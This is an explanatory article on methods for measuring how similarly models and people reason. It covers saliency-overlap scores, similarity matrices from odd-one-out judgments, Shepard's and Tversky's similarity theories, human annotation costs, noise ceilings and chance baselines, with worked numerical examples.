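# Measuring how similar a model's reasoning is to human reasoning: explanation-based and representation-based methods

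## What it means for a model to reason like a person

Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience have developed explanation-based and representation-based methods to measure how similarly models and people reach their answers. Explanation-based methods compare what a model relied on for a decision, such as pixels, words or stated reasons, with what people rely on. Representation-based methods compare how a model arranges items internally with how people judge those items to be related. The literature often calls this similarity "human-AI alignment", meaning agreement in reasoning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, distinguish it from the better-known problem of aligning AI systems with human values.

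### One diagnosis, two routes

Suppose a doctor and a model look at the same chest X-ray and both report a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air escapes from the lung and is trapped around it in the chest. The doctor has looked for the edge of the lung. The model may have responded to a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Most patients with a drain have already been diagnosed with a collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains will often be right.

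In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier example of a possible shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) scored 0.940 on X-rays with chest drains and 0.770 on X-rays without them. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network therefore did worse on patients without drains, for whom a diagnosis would be new information. The gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, since a lung that needed draining may also have collapsed further and be easier to spot. The gap also varies between models. Pedersen and colleagues found a gap of only 0.028 when they tested MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest images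 and medical text. However, their drain labels were unreliable. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but clearly showed one.

Exam questions raise the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested thirteen configurations of openly available models on multiple-choice medical questions that come with an image. The models averaged 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. One cue was that the correct option was sometimes conspicuously longer or more specific than the others. When the team rewrote 306 such questions to remove this cue while keeping the medical content and the correct answer, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited ones slightly less often, which suggests that they had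 been relying on the cue. These results don't mean that the models ignore images, but they do mean that a model can reach a correct answer in several ways and that the score doesn't show which one it used.

*DrVD-Bench* (2025) tests the intermediate step. On CT scans, two leading models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 52% and 71% on diagnosis but only 28% on questions about the lesion that should support the diagnosis. If a doctor showed the same gap, we would have reason to doubt how the doctor reached the diagnoses.

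Agreement between two systems' answers is much less informative about their internal processes than disagreement, because different processes can produce the same answer. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, compare the situation to sorting algorithms. Quicksort and bubblesort put a list in order by very different steps, and anyone who sees only the finished list can't tell them apart. But if two systems give different answers to the same item, they differ in how they represent it or in how they turn the representation into an answer.

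### What the methods compare

An input feature is one piece of what the model receives, such as a pixel or region of a photograph or a word in a sentence. A saliency method scores how much each input feature mattered to the output. When a model labels a photograph "dog", the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. A bright patch on the dog's head means that those pixels strongly influenced the label. MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* describes a tool, Shared Interest, that compares such patches with boxes people have drawn around the relevant object. A dermatologist used it to examine a model that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. Within about half an hour, he decided not to trust the model because too many of its predictions were based on image artifacts rather than the lesion.

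An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an item. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose a model uses just two and represents a dog as (0.9, 0.1), a wolf as (0.8, 0.2) and a canoe as (0.1, 0.9). If we plot these as points, the dog is 0.14 from the wolf and 1.13 from the canoe, so the wolf is the dog's nearest neighbour. With more items, we can list the dog's ten or fifty nearest neighbours, called its local neighbourhood, and count how many also appear on a list built from human judgments.

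A concept, such as "wheel", is a pattern that the model has learned to detect internally. The round patch of pixels in one photograph of a bicycle is a group of input features. The concept is whatever inside the network responds to that patch and also to the wheels of lorries and prams in other photographs. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters because a heatmap can highlight the wheel without showing whether the network responded to the round shape, the spokes or the rubber.

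### Similarity as distance

Comparing a model's reasoning with a person's requires a rule for how similar two things are. Psychologists were working on such rules long before there were neural networks to apply them to, and explanation-based and representation-based methods each follow a different one.

Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford, treated similarity as closeness in a mental space. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, describe the procedure, multidimensional scaling. The researcher collects a similarity score for every pair of items, and an algorithm then shifts points around until similar items sit close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Shepard's law concerns how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The usual form is an exponential curve,

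$$g(d) = a\,e^{-bd} + c,$$

where $d$ is the distance between two items, $b$ sets how steep the fall is, and $a$ and $c$ fit the curve to the rating scale.

Shepard also gave an argument for why the curve should have this shape, which he and Kannappan restate in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. An animal that finds an unfamiliar plant edible must judge whether a second plant is edible too. The first plant belongs to a natural kind that fills a region of the animal's mental space, but the animal doesn't know how large the region is or where its edges are. Its judgment should therefore depend on how many of the possible regions around the first plant also contain the second. Points near the first plant share most of those regions with it, while distant points share only the largest. Averaging over all the possible regions gives a roughly exponential curve for any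 reasonable guess about their sizes, and an exactly exponential one for the guess that assumes least.

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli such as colours and tones. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 human judgments. Some participants rated how similar two pictured items were. Others read that one item contained a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the other was to contain it. The exponential curve fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. Scaling places similar items close together by design, so a downward slope was expected, and the test supports only the curve's exponential shape. The analysis also used a single number for each pair, regardless of which item came first.

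### Similarity as shared and distinctive features

That last step is harmless only if order doesn't matter. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that it does, and proposed to drop distance altogether. In Tversky's contrast model a person describes each object by a set of features, and judges similarity by weighing the features that two objects share against those that set them apart:

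$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of objects $a$ and $b$. The set $A \cap B$ contains the features that both objects have, $A - B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B - A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and the nonnegative weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. A "feature" in this model is a property in someone's description of a thing, such as having eyes or being complex, which is a looser notion than an input feature in machine learning.

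Block letters are an easy example if we treat their strokes as features. E has four strokes, F has three of the same ones, and I has only the upright. With all weights set to 1, the similarity of two letters is the number of strokes they share minus the number they don't. E and F score 3 − 1 = 2, E and I score 1 − 3 = −2, and F and I score 1 − 2 = −1. So E is closer to F than to I, and I is closer to F than to E, as most readers would probably say.

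Tversky's focusing hypothesis holds that people judging how similar $a$ is to $b$ attend mainly to $a$, the subject of the sentence, so the weight $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the similarity of F to E is 2.5 and the similarity of E to F is 2, so the plainer object, F, resembles the richer one, E, more than E resembles F.

People tend to judge a less prominent item as more similar to a more prominent one than the other way round. Tversky tested this with 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Asked which phrase they preferred, 66 of 69 students chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with each group seeing the countries in the opposite order. Average ratings were reliably higher when the less prominent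 country came first. The effect also appeared in a task with no sentence to interpret, in which 32 people saw two letters for about a millisecond each, one of them serving as the standard, and reported whether they were the same. They mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all its strokes, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was the simpler letter.

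A pure distance account can't explain such results. The distance from $a$ to $b$ always equals the distance from $b$ to $a$, so one map can't give two different similarities for the same pair. Tversky also objected to the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct path is never longer than a detour. Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography, and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, yet Jamaica and Russia seemed nothing alike. He thought this example was suggestive rather than decisive, and granted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings.

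The dispute bears directly on present-day models, because most of them store each item as one fixed point. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed points picked the dog, leaving two vehicles. People who saw the three beside a picture of a deer picked the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals in them. Born and colleagues let the context picture change how much each direction in the embedding space counts, an idea with roots in Robert Nosofsky's work of the 1980s, and predicted human choices up to 15% more accurately than a model that ignored context. Their change lets the geometric account handle context, but the similarity score for two items is still the same in either order, and they leave asymmetric comparisons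 to future work.

Representation-based methods mostly inherit Shepard's picture, with its convenience and its blind spot. Explanation-based methods are closer to Tversky in their arithmetic. He also proposed a ratio version of his model,

$$S(a,b) = \frac{f(A \cap B)}{f(A \cap B) + \alpha f(A - B) + \beta f(B - A)},$$

and if $A$ is the set of pixels that a saliency method marks, $B$ the set that a person marks, and both weights are 1, the result is the shared area divided by the total marked area, which is one of the standard coverage scores for comparing the two.

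### A common scheme

Muttenthaler and colleagues reviewed studies from three disciplines and found the same five parts in most of them: shared items, two systems that respond to the items, measurements taken from each system, embeddings inferred from the measurements, and an alignment function that turns the two sets of embeddings into one number. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, where Bob can be a neural network. Both look at the same animal pictures, each fills in a table of how similar every pair is, and comparing the tables gives their alignment. One simple score is the share of all questions of the form "is the first animal closer to the second than to the third?" on which Alice and Bob agree.

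The scheme grew out of work on representations, but it can cover both explanation-based and representation-based methods because it allows any form of measurement that can be sensibly compared, and its embedding step is optional.

| Part | Explanation-based example | Representation-based example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared items | Photographs of skin lesions | Photographs of animals |
| Two systems | A diagnostic model and a dermatologist | A vision model and a group of volunteers |
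| Measurements | Saliency scores; a region the dermatologist draws | Activity in one layer of the network; similarity ratings |
| Embeddings | Two sets of marked pixels | Two tables of pairwise similarities |
| Alignment function | Overlap between the sets | Correlation between the tables |

Every row involves a choice, and the choice of alignment function alone can reverse the conclusion about whether two systems are similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system in which 99% of the neurons encode signal A and 1% encode signal B, and another with the proportions swapped. Predicting one system's activity from the other's by regression would rate them as identical, since both carry the same information. Correlating their similarity tables would rate them as very different, since the first system mostly encodes A and the second mostly encodes B.

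The alignment function compares only proxies for reasoning. Researchers can in principle read out every internal value of a model, but they still have to choose a layer and a way to summarise it. A saliency map is also an estimate, and Angie Boggust, who led the work on Shared Interest, cautions that the tool is only as good as the saliency method it uses. The human data are even more indirect. A box around a lesion records what someone thought worth marking, and a similarity rating is an answer to one particular question. Marjieh and colleagues asked two questions about the same photographs, one about likeness and one about the made-up enzyme. The answers correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise in the ratings may explain part of the disagreement, but a model that matched one set of answers perfectly could still look like a poor match for the other.

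## Choosing and collecting the human side of the comparison

To compare a model with people, a researcher first has to choose what will represent the people. This human reference can be marks on the input, similarity judgments, or an existing hierarchy written by specialists. These materials vary widely in price, and the cheapest tend to be the least like a record of anyone's reasoning.

### Marks on the input

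The simplest mark is a box around an object. Annotators used to draw one by clicking the corners of an imaginary rectangle, which is awkward because the corners often lie outside the object. In extreme clicking, they instead click the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points. Annotators drew 90% of the boxes in *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) this way, and boxes across the dataset took 7.4 seconds on average. Under the older procedure for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, drawing a box took 25.5 seconds, or 42 seconds including checking it and looking for more objects. Annotators in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) earned $0.15 for every ten images, or about $7.70 an hour.

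A segmentation follows the object's outline, so it leaves out the background that fills the corners of a box. It also takes longer to draw. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) cites a user study by Jain and Grauman in which the same annotators, working on the same images, needed 54 seconds for an outline and 7 for a box. Correcting an outline proposed by software should be faster than drawing one, but it's hard to tell by how much. One widely quoted comparison gives 34 seconds for a corrected outline and 108 for a hand-drawn one. As *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, the 108 seconds is an estimate from older data, and nobody timed the same people on both tasks.

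Boxes and segmentations record where an object is, not what a person used to recognise it. Someone may recognise a dog from its face, or partly from the lead and the park around it, but would draw the same box either way. If people and a model both rely on the dog's face, the model's saliency map will cover only a small part of the box, and a score that rewards covering the whole box will make the model look unlike people. If both also use the park, scoring against the box will treat the model's use of it as an error. Boxes are better evidence of whether the model relied on the object at all, which is often enough to expose a shortcut.

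For text, annotators read a passage and highlight the words that justify its label. Given the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" and the label "positive", most people would probably highlight "superb". Highlighting adds little to the reading time, and the highlighted words come closer to a reason than a box does. But people choose the words after they have understood the sentence, and they can miss some that mattered. In this review, "but" gives the second half more weight than the first, yet an annotator could easily leave it unmarked.

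Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, built an online game called ClickMe to collect the same kind of information for photographs. A player sees a photograph with the object's name above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising the object. A neural network receives only the painted areas and tries to name the object. The round ends when the right name is among the network's top five guesses or after seven seconds, and quicker rounds earn more points. The best players in 25 contests won gift cards. Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, about 2.4 maps each.

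Players mostly painted animals' faces, even those of snakes, and vehicle parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits. To check that these parts matter, Linsley and colleagues hid most of each photograph and flashed the rest at 60 people, who had about half a second to decide whether it showed an animal. Accuracy reached its maximum when 40% of the painted features were visible, which was only 6% of the photograph. Another 60 people saw the areas that attract attention when viewers have no particular task, and their accuracy reached its maximum only when the whole image was visible. The painted parts are therefore enough to tell animals from other things, but they may not be enough to tell a wolf from a husky, and people may normally use more than they need.

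There is also little sign that players learned what helped the network rather than what would help a person. The 200 most frequent players got a correct answer from the network in 53.64% of their earlier rounds and 53.61% of their later ones. For ten photographs, ClickMe maps correlated at 0.59 with maps from Clicktionary, an earlier game described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), in which a second person did the guessing. ClickMe maps are therefore a reasonable measure of what people believe is informative, and researchers have since used them to train and test models. They don't record how people recognize an object, since players know its name before they start painting.

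### Judgments of similarity

The obvious way to measure how similar two things seem to people is to ask them for a rating. In *Applying artificial vision models to human scene understanding*, 567 people rated the similarity of pairs of scenes from 1 to 7. A hundred scenes make 4,950 pairs, so collecting 20 ratings per pair took 99,000 ratings. The number of pairs for $n$ items is $n(n-1)/2$, so doubling the items roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed. The 360 photographs of rocks in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) make 64,620 pairs, most of which had only one or two human ratings.

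Ratings are also hard to pool, because one person's 5 may be another person's 3. *Material fictions* gives this as a reason to have people choose among three images instead, and *Aligned Machine* (2026) cites evidence that forced choices are easier to make and more reliable than ratings.

Another way to save money is to have a model do the rating. Sanders and colleagues asked several models that process both images and text to rate all 64,620 pairs of rocks, then used the ratings to predict how people sort rocks into categories. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o gave better predictions than human ratings did. This may be useful to psychologists who need a cleaner representation of the rocks than sparse human data can provide. But model ratings can't replace human ratings in a test of whether models resemble people, because the test would then only compare one model with another.

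In an odd-one-out task, people see three items and choose the one that fits least well. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, used this task to build a dataset of 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Participants worked online and received $0.10 for every 20 choices. Each choice took a little under three seconds. The team gathered about 5.52 million choices and discarded nearly 15% of them, mostly from workers who answered too fast or too repetitively. At the stated rate, all 5.52 million would have cost about $27,600.

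An odd-one-out choice is also a statement about the two items left over. *From photos to sketches* gives the usual rule for turning choices into similarities. The similarity of two items is the share of trials showing both in which people picked the third item as the odd one out. Suppose that ten people judge every possible triplet of a dog, a wolf, a canoe and a lorry:

| Triplet | Votes for the odd one out |
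|---|---|
| Dog, wolf, canoe | Canoe 9, wolf 1 |
| Dog, wolf, lorry | Lorry 9, wolf 1 |
| Dog, canoe, lorry | Dog 8, canoe 2 |
| Wolf, canoe, lorry | Wolf 9, lorry 1 |

The dog and the wolf appear together in the first two triplets, for a total of 20 trials. People rejected the canoe in nine of these and the lorry in another nine, so the similarity is 18/20, or 0.90. The dog and the lorry appear together in the second and third triplets. One person rejected the wolf and two rejected the canoe, which gives 3/20, or 0.15. The same calculation for every pair fills the matrix:

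| | Dog | Wolf | Canoe | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Wolf** | 0.90 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Canoe** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.85 |
| **Lorry** | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |

The diagonal is 1 by convention. The canoe and the lorry score 0.85 because the only alternatives were animals. If we added a kayak and a bus, their score would probably fall sharply, even though people's views of canoes and lorries would not have changed. A similarity matrix from this task therefore describes items relative to the rest of the set, so a model should be tested on the same set.

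Collecting judgments on every triplet is feasible only for small sets of objects. In *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, the researchers divided all 14,190 possible triplets of 45 objects into 43 groups of 330. The 1,854 THINGS objects make 1.06 billion triplets, and Hebart and colleagues collected less than half a percent as many judgments. They could collect so few because each choice carries information about three pairs, and they selected the triplets so that each pair appeared about eight times on average. They then fitted a 66-dimensional statistical model to the choices, which fills in much of the missing data.

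### Hierarchies that already exist

Researchers can obtain some human references with almost no work, because specialists have already built them. WordNet is a database of English in which lexicographers grouped words by meaning and linked them by relations such as "is a kind of". The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) arranges diagnoses into chapters, blocks and individual codes. Researchers can check whether a model's confusions follow such a hierarchy, for instance whether it confuses closely related diseases more often than distantly related ones.

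These hierarchies record how a field has agreed to organise its terms, which may differ from how people think. WordNet groups whales with bats because both are mammals, but someone judging by appearance would group whales with sharks. ICD-10 puts tuberculosis of the lung in its chapter on infections and most pneumonia in its chapter on the respiratory system, but a lung specialist may see the two as close alternative diagnoses for the same patient. If a model confuses them, its error is large when measured by distance in the ICD-10 hierarchy, even though the specialist may find it understandable.

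### How far people agree

People disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so no model can match every human judgment. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model could reach in spite of this. Suppose that a model's similarity scores correlate at 0.60 with the judgments of one group of people, and that a second group's judgments correlate with the first group's at 0.80. Researchers usually divide the first number by the second:

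$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75$$

The model agrees with people 75% as well as people agree with one another. A model could do better than 0.80, because both groups' judgments contain noise and a perfect model of what the groups have in common would not. If the two groups are equally noisy, that perfect model would correlate with each of them at $\sqrt{0.80}$, or about 0.89. Dividing our model's correlation by that ceiling gives 0.67.

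Normalising makes results from different datasets easier to compare, but it hides how good the data were. A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.40 scores 0.75, even though people hardly agree among themselves and there is little for the model to match. It's safer to publish the raw figure too. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures for a statistical summary of the THINGS judgments, which captured 82.85% of all the variation in similarity between images, or 91.20% of the variation that could be explained given the noise.

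The ceiling also depends on how researchers measure it. Linsley and colleagues compared ClickMe maps from two randomly chosen players and found an average correlation of 0.58. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) split the players into halves and found a correlation of 0.66. It was probably higher in part because averaging several maps removes some of the noise. The most human-like of their 84 networks scored 38% of this ceiling, which implies a raw correlation of about 0.25. With a ceiling of 0.58, it would have scored 43%.

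A model that has learned nothing about the image can still score above zero. When Linsley and colleagues compared two players' maps of two different photographs, the maps still correlated at 0.18, or 31% of the 0.58 ceiling. One reason is that people tend to paint near the middle. Fel and colleagues tested this by using the average of all the maps as a fixed guess for every photograph, and only 42 of the 84 networks did better.

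For accuracy scores, the level to subtract is easier to identify because it is the accuracy of guessing. In THINGS, guessing gives 33%, and the ceiling, estimated from different people's answers to the same triplets, is about 68%. The 66-dimension model predicted 64.1% of choices, which is 94% of the ceiling. If we first subtract the guessing rate from both the model's accuracy and the ceiling, the figure falls to 88%.

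### Whose judgments?

Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 trials apart, and the ceiling rose from 68% to 86%. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, so 86% is probably too high. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS comes from people consistently seeing the objects differently, rather than from carelessness.

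Pooling responses from people who judge differently can produce a pattern that fits none of them. Suppose three people rank three distorted copies of a photograph by their similarity to the original. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet by majority vote A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A model that matched one of these people exactly would get a mediocre score against the pooled data. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses real choices of this type, with 40 responses to each comparison, and concludes that differences between individuals may be enough to explain the apparent inconsistency.

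Expertise is one source of such differences. Almost anyone can draw a box around a dog, but marking the edge of a collapsed lung takes someone trained to read medical images, whose time is more expensive. Training may also change which things seem alike. A beginner might group rocks by colour, and a geologist by how they formed. If the model is meant to assist geologists, beginners' judgments are the wrong reference, even if beginners agree with one another.

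Culture is harder to assess because the large datasets include so little cultural variation. The THINGS objects come from a list meant to represent American English, and all 567 people who rated the scenes reported living in the United States. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a long line of research on whether people from different cultures and language groups, or children and adults, represent the world in the same way. Until a dataset covers those groups, a high score against it shows only that a model resembles the people who took part.

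### Judgments change with context

The same person can also give different answers in different contexts. Born and colleagues developed a model that adjusts similarity to a context picture and tested it on human judgments that Roads and Love published in 2021. In the original task, people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six odd-one-out problems. Each problem combined the two chosen pictures with one of the six rejected pictures, which became the odd one out. The central picture became the context.

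They trained on about a million of these problems and tested on 125,710 more, using three vision models, each in its original version and in a version already trained to match human similarity judgments. Taking context into account raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points over the model that ignored it. For the human-matched version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%.

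The design probably exaggerates the effect. The "odd one out" is always a picture that the participant found less like the central one, and only the context-sensitive model received the central picture, so some improvement was likely from the start. The conversion also assumes that the two chosen pictures resemble each other, but someone might match a deer with both a dog, because both are animals, and a canoe, because both belong in a forest. Only one person saw each trial, so the team had to pool trials whose pictures came from the same categories to estimate a noise ceiling.

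Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, offer more direct evidence because they changed the question and kept the objects the same. They divided 695 students in Sydney into six groups and showed them triplets from a set of 190 objects, as pictures or as words. Depending on the group, students chose the two objects that looked most alike, were most alike in concept, or were most likely to occur together. For a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the concept question pairs the two birds, while the co-occurrence question pairs the chick with the tractor because both belong on a farm. The resulting matrices clustered by question, with the picture and word versions of each question close together. Practice trials with feedback had taught students which kind of answer to give, so the study shows how much instruction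 can change judgments, but not how much they vary without it.

Participants in THINGS received no such instruction, so each decided what made an object the odd one out. One person may have judged by colour and another by use. Some of the disagreement behind the 68% ceiling may therefore come from people using different criteria. A researcher who cares about only one criterion, for example to test whether a model groups tools by function, would do better to ask participants to judge by that criterion and accept a smaller dataset.

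## Comparing what the model relied on with what people marked

To compare a model's reasoning with people's marks of what matters in an input, a researcher also needs a record of what the model relied on. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) treats each record as a set of input features and measures how much the two sets overlap. The scores are easy to compute but harder to interpret, because the same model can score very high or very low depending on how the researcher prepared the sets.

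### From a heatmap to three scores

The researcher first chooses a saliency method. Vanilla Gradients scores each pixel by how much a slight change in it would alter the model's output, and it often produces scattered dots. LIME splits the image into patches of similar pixels, hides different combinations of patches, and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the patches still visible. Each patch's score is its weight in this formula. Grad-CAM uses the last layers of a convolutional network (a model that scans images with small filters) and produces smooth blobs. All these scores are estimates, and researchers need separate tests to check whether they are faithful to the model.

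The researcher then keeps only the input features that score above a chosen threshold, and these form the set $S$. With LIME, Boggust and colleagues kept the five patches that most favoured the model's prediction. With Vanilla Gradients, they kept every pixel that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's average. The other set, $G$, comes from the human reference and might contain all the pixels inside a box or all the words an annotator highlighted.

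Three coverage scores compare the sets:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

$$\text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of input features in". IoU (intersection over union) is the number of input features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Ground truth coverage is the share of the human-marked features that the model also relied on ("ground truth" is the usual machine-learning term for the human reference). Saliency coverage is the share of the model's features that people also marked. All three are cases of Tversky's ratio model. IoU penalizes features unique to either set, while each coverage score penalizes features unique to just one of them.

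Suppose a person's box around a dog contains 100 pixels, the model's salient set contains 60, and 45 pixels are in both. The two sets together contain 100 + 60 − 45 = 115 pixels, so IoU is 45/115, or 0.39. Ground truth coverage is 45/100, or 0.45, and saliency coverage is 45/60, or 0.75. Most of the pixels the model relied on were inside the box, but they covered less than half of it.

This can't be seen from IoU alone. If the salient set had 167 pixels and shared 75 with the box, IoU would still be 0.39, but ground truth coverage would be 0.75 and saliency coverage 0.45. The model would then have relied on most of the dog and a lot of background.

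### How the threshold changes the scores

Suppose the photograph of the dog has 250 pixels in all. If the researcher lowers the threshold, more pixels enter the salient set, and the scores might change as follows:

| Pixels in $S$ | Shared with $G$ | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 80 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
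| 250 (whole image) | 100 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Every row uses the same model, photograph and heatmap. The model seems to rely on a small part of the dog with 20 pixels, and on the dog and its surroundings with 150. Boggust and colleagues applied nine thresholding rules to seven saliency methods on photographs of vehicles, and stricter rules generally raised saliency coverage and lowered the other two scores. They advise comparing scores only when both the saliency method and the thresholding rule are the same.

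One common rule is to keep a fixed percentage of pixels, such as the top 25%, but the maximum possible scores then depend on the object's size. If an object fills 5% of the image, saliency coverage can't exceed 0.20, even if the salient set contains the entire object. If the object fills half of the image, ground truth coverage can't exceed 0.50. A fixed percentage is therefore safest when the marked regions are about the same size, as in standardised medical scans.

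For text, Boggust and colleagues used a threshold based on the model's behaviour. They added words in order of importance until the model, given only those words, made its original prediction with 85% confidence. This threshold is less arbitrary than a percentage because it defines the salient set as words that are enough for the model to make its prediction.

Another solution is to do without a threshold and weight each pixel by its saliency score. If $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 inside the human-marked region and 0 outside it, the weighted version of saliency coverage is

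$$\frac{\sum_i a_i g_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

If a pixel inside the box scores 0.9, one outside it scores 0.1, and both pass the threshold, ordinary saliency coverage is 0.50, but the weighted version is 0.90. *Score-CAM* (2019) uses the weighted version to evaluate a new saliency method. In medical imaging, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) combines the two approaches. It scores the most salient pixels and the whole heatmap separately, and also measures the share of expert-drawn boxes in which the heatmap highlights anything.

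Weighted and thresholded scores can lead to different conclusions. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, compared them using four saliency methods and four datasets: flat shapes, solid shapes, brain scans and lung scans. They made four versions of the human reference from each marked region: the filled region, its outline, a box and a single point. They then ranked the combinations by weighted scores and again by thresholded scores, and measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Agreement was 0.67 for the flat shapes and 0.42 for both the solid shapes and the brain scans, but −0.17 for the lung scans. On the lung scans, the best-fitting version of the human reference changed for three of the four saliency methods.

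With so few methods, one or two swaps can change these figures a lot, so they are better evidence that the choice matters than of how much it matters. Karagoz and colleagues also varied the threshold from the top 1% of pixels to the whole image. IoU was moderately sensitive to the threshold, while the pointing game, which checks only whether the single most salient pixel lies inside the human-marked region, hardly changed. They recommend publishing results for a range of thresholds, which takes little extra work once the heatmaps exist.

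### Overlap by chance

A salient set unrelated to the object will still overlap with it by chance. The dog's box fills 100 of the 250 pixels, or 40% of the image. If we pick 60 pixels at random, we should expect 24 to fall inside the box, which gives a saliency coverage of 0.40, a ground truth coverage of 0.24 and an IoU of 0.18. The model's saliency coverage of 0.75 is 0.35 above this chance level.

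One way to adjust for this is to divide the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.58$$

If the box filled 70% of the image, the same saliency coverage would give only 0.05/0.30, or 0.17. IoU needs a similar correction, because a heatmap that marks every pixel contains no information about the model but has an IoU of 0.40 (last row of the table), higher than the 0.39 in our original example.

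Large objects are common. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) compared several ways of drawing a box around the object in ImageNet photographs. A box around the entire image was close enough to count as correct about 40% of the time. To limit this problem, *Score-CAM* excluded photographs in which the object filled more than half the frame.

Random pixels are also too weak a baseline, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In the 2017 comparison, a fixed box in the centre of every photograph was correct 53.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for boxes based on gradients and 63.1% for the best method. The gradient method was therefore only 4.6 percentage points better than a box placed without using the image, which a comparison with random guessing would not show.

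A stricter test is to score each heatmap against the human reference for a different photograph. This keeps the tendency to mark the middle but removes any connection with the particular image. Linsley and colleagues measured a baseline of this kind for people and found that ClickMe maps from different photographs still correlated at 0.18. A researcher can compute one for a model by shuffling the human references, which requires no new data.

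### Eight patterns of agreement and error

A coverage score is more informative alongside whether the model's answer was correct. Boggust and colleagues sorted predictions by both and arrived at eight recurring patterns:

| Scores | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: nearly all of a lorry matters for "trailer truck" | Confuser: a moped matters, but the model answers "motor scooter" |
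| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset: only the tyre matters for "tractor" | Insufficient subset: the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart lead to "whippet" |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks matter for "streetcar" | Context confusion: a lorry and the field beside it lead to "harvester" |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context: a helmet matters for "snowmobile" | Distractor: a church behind a moped leads to "church" |

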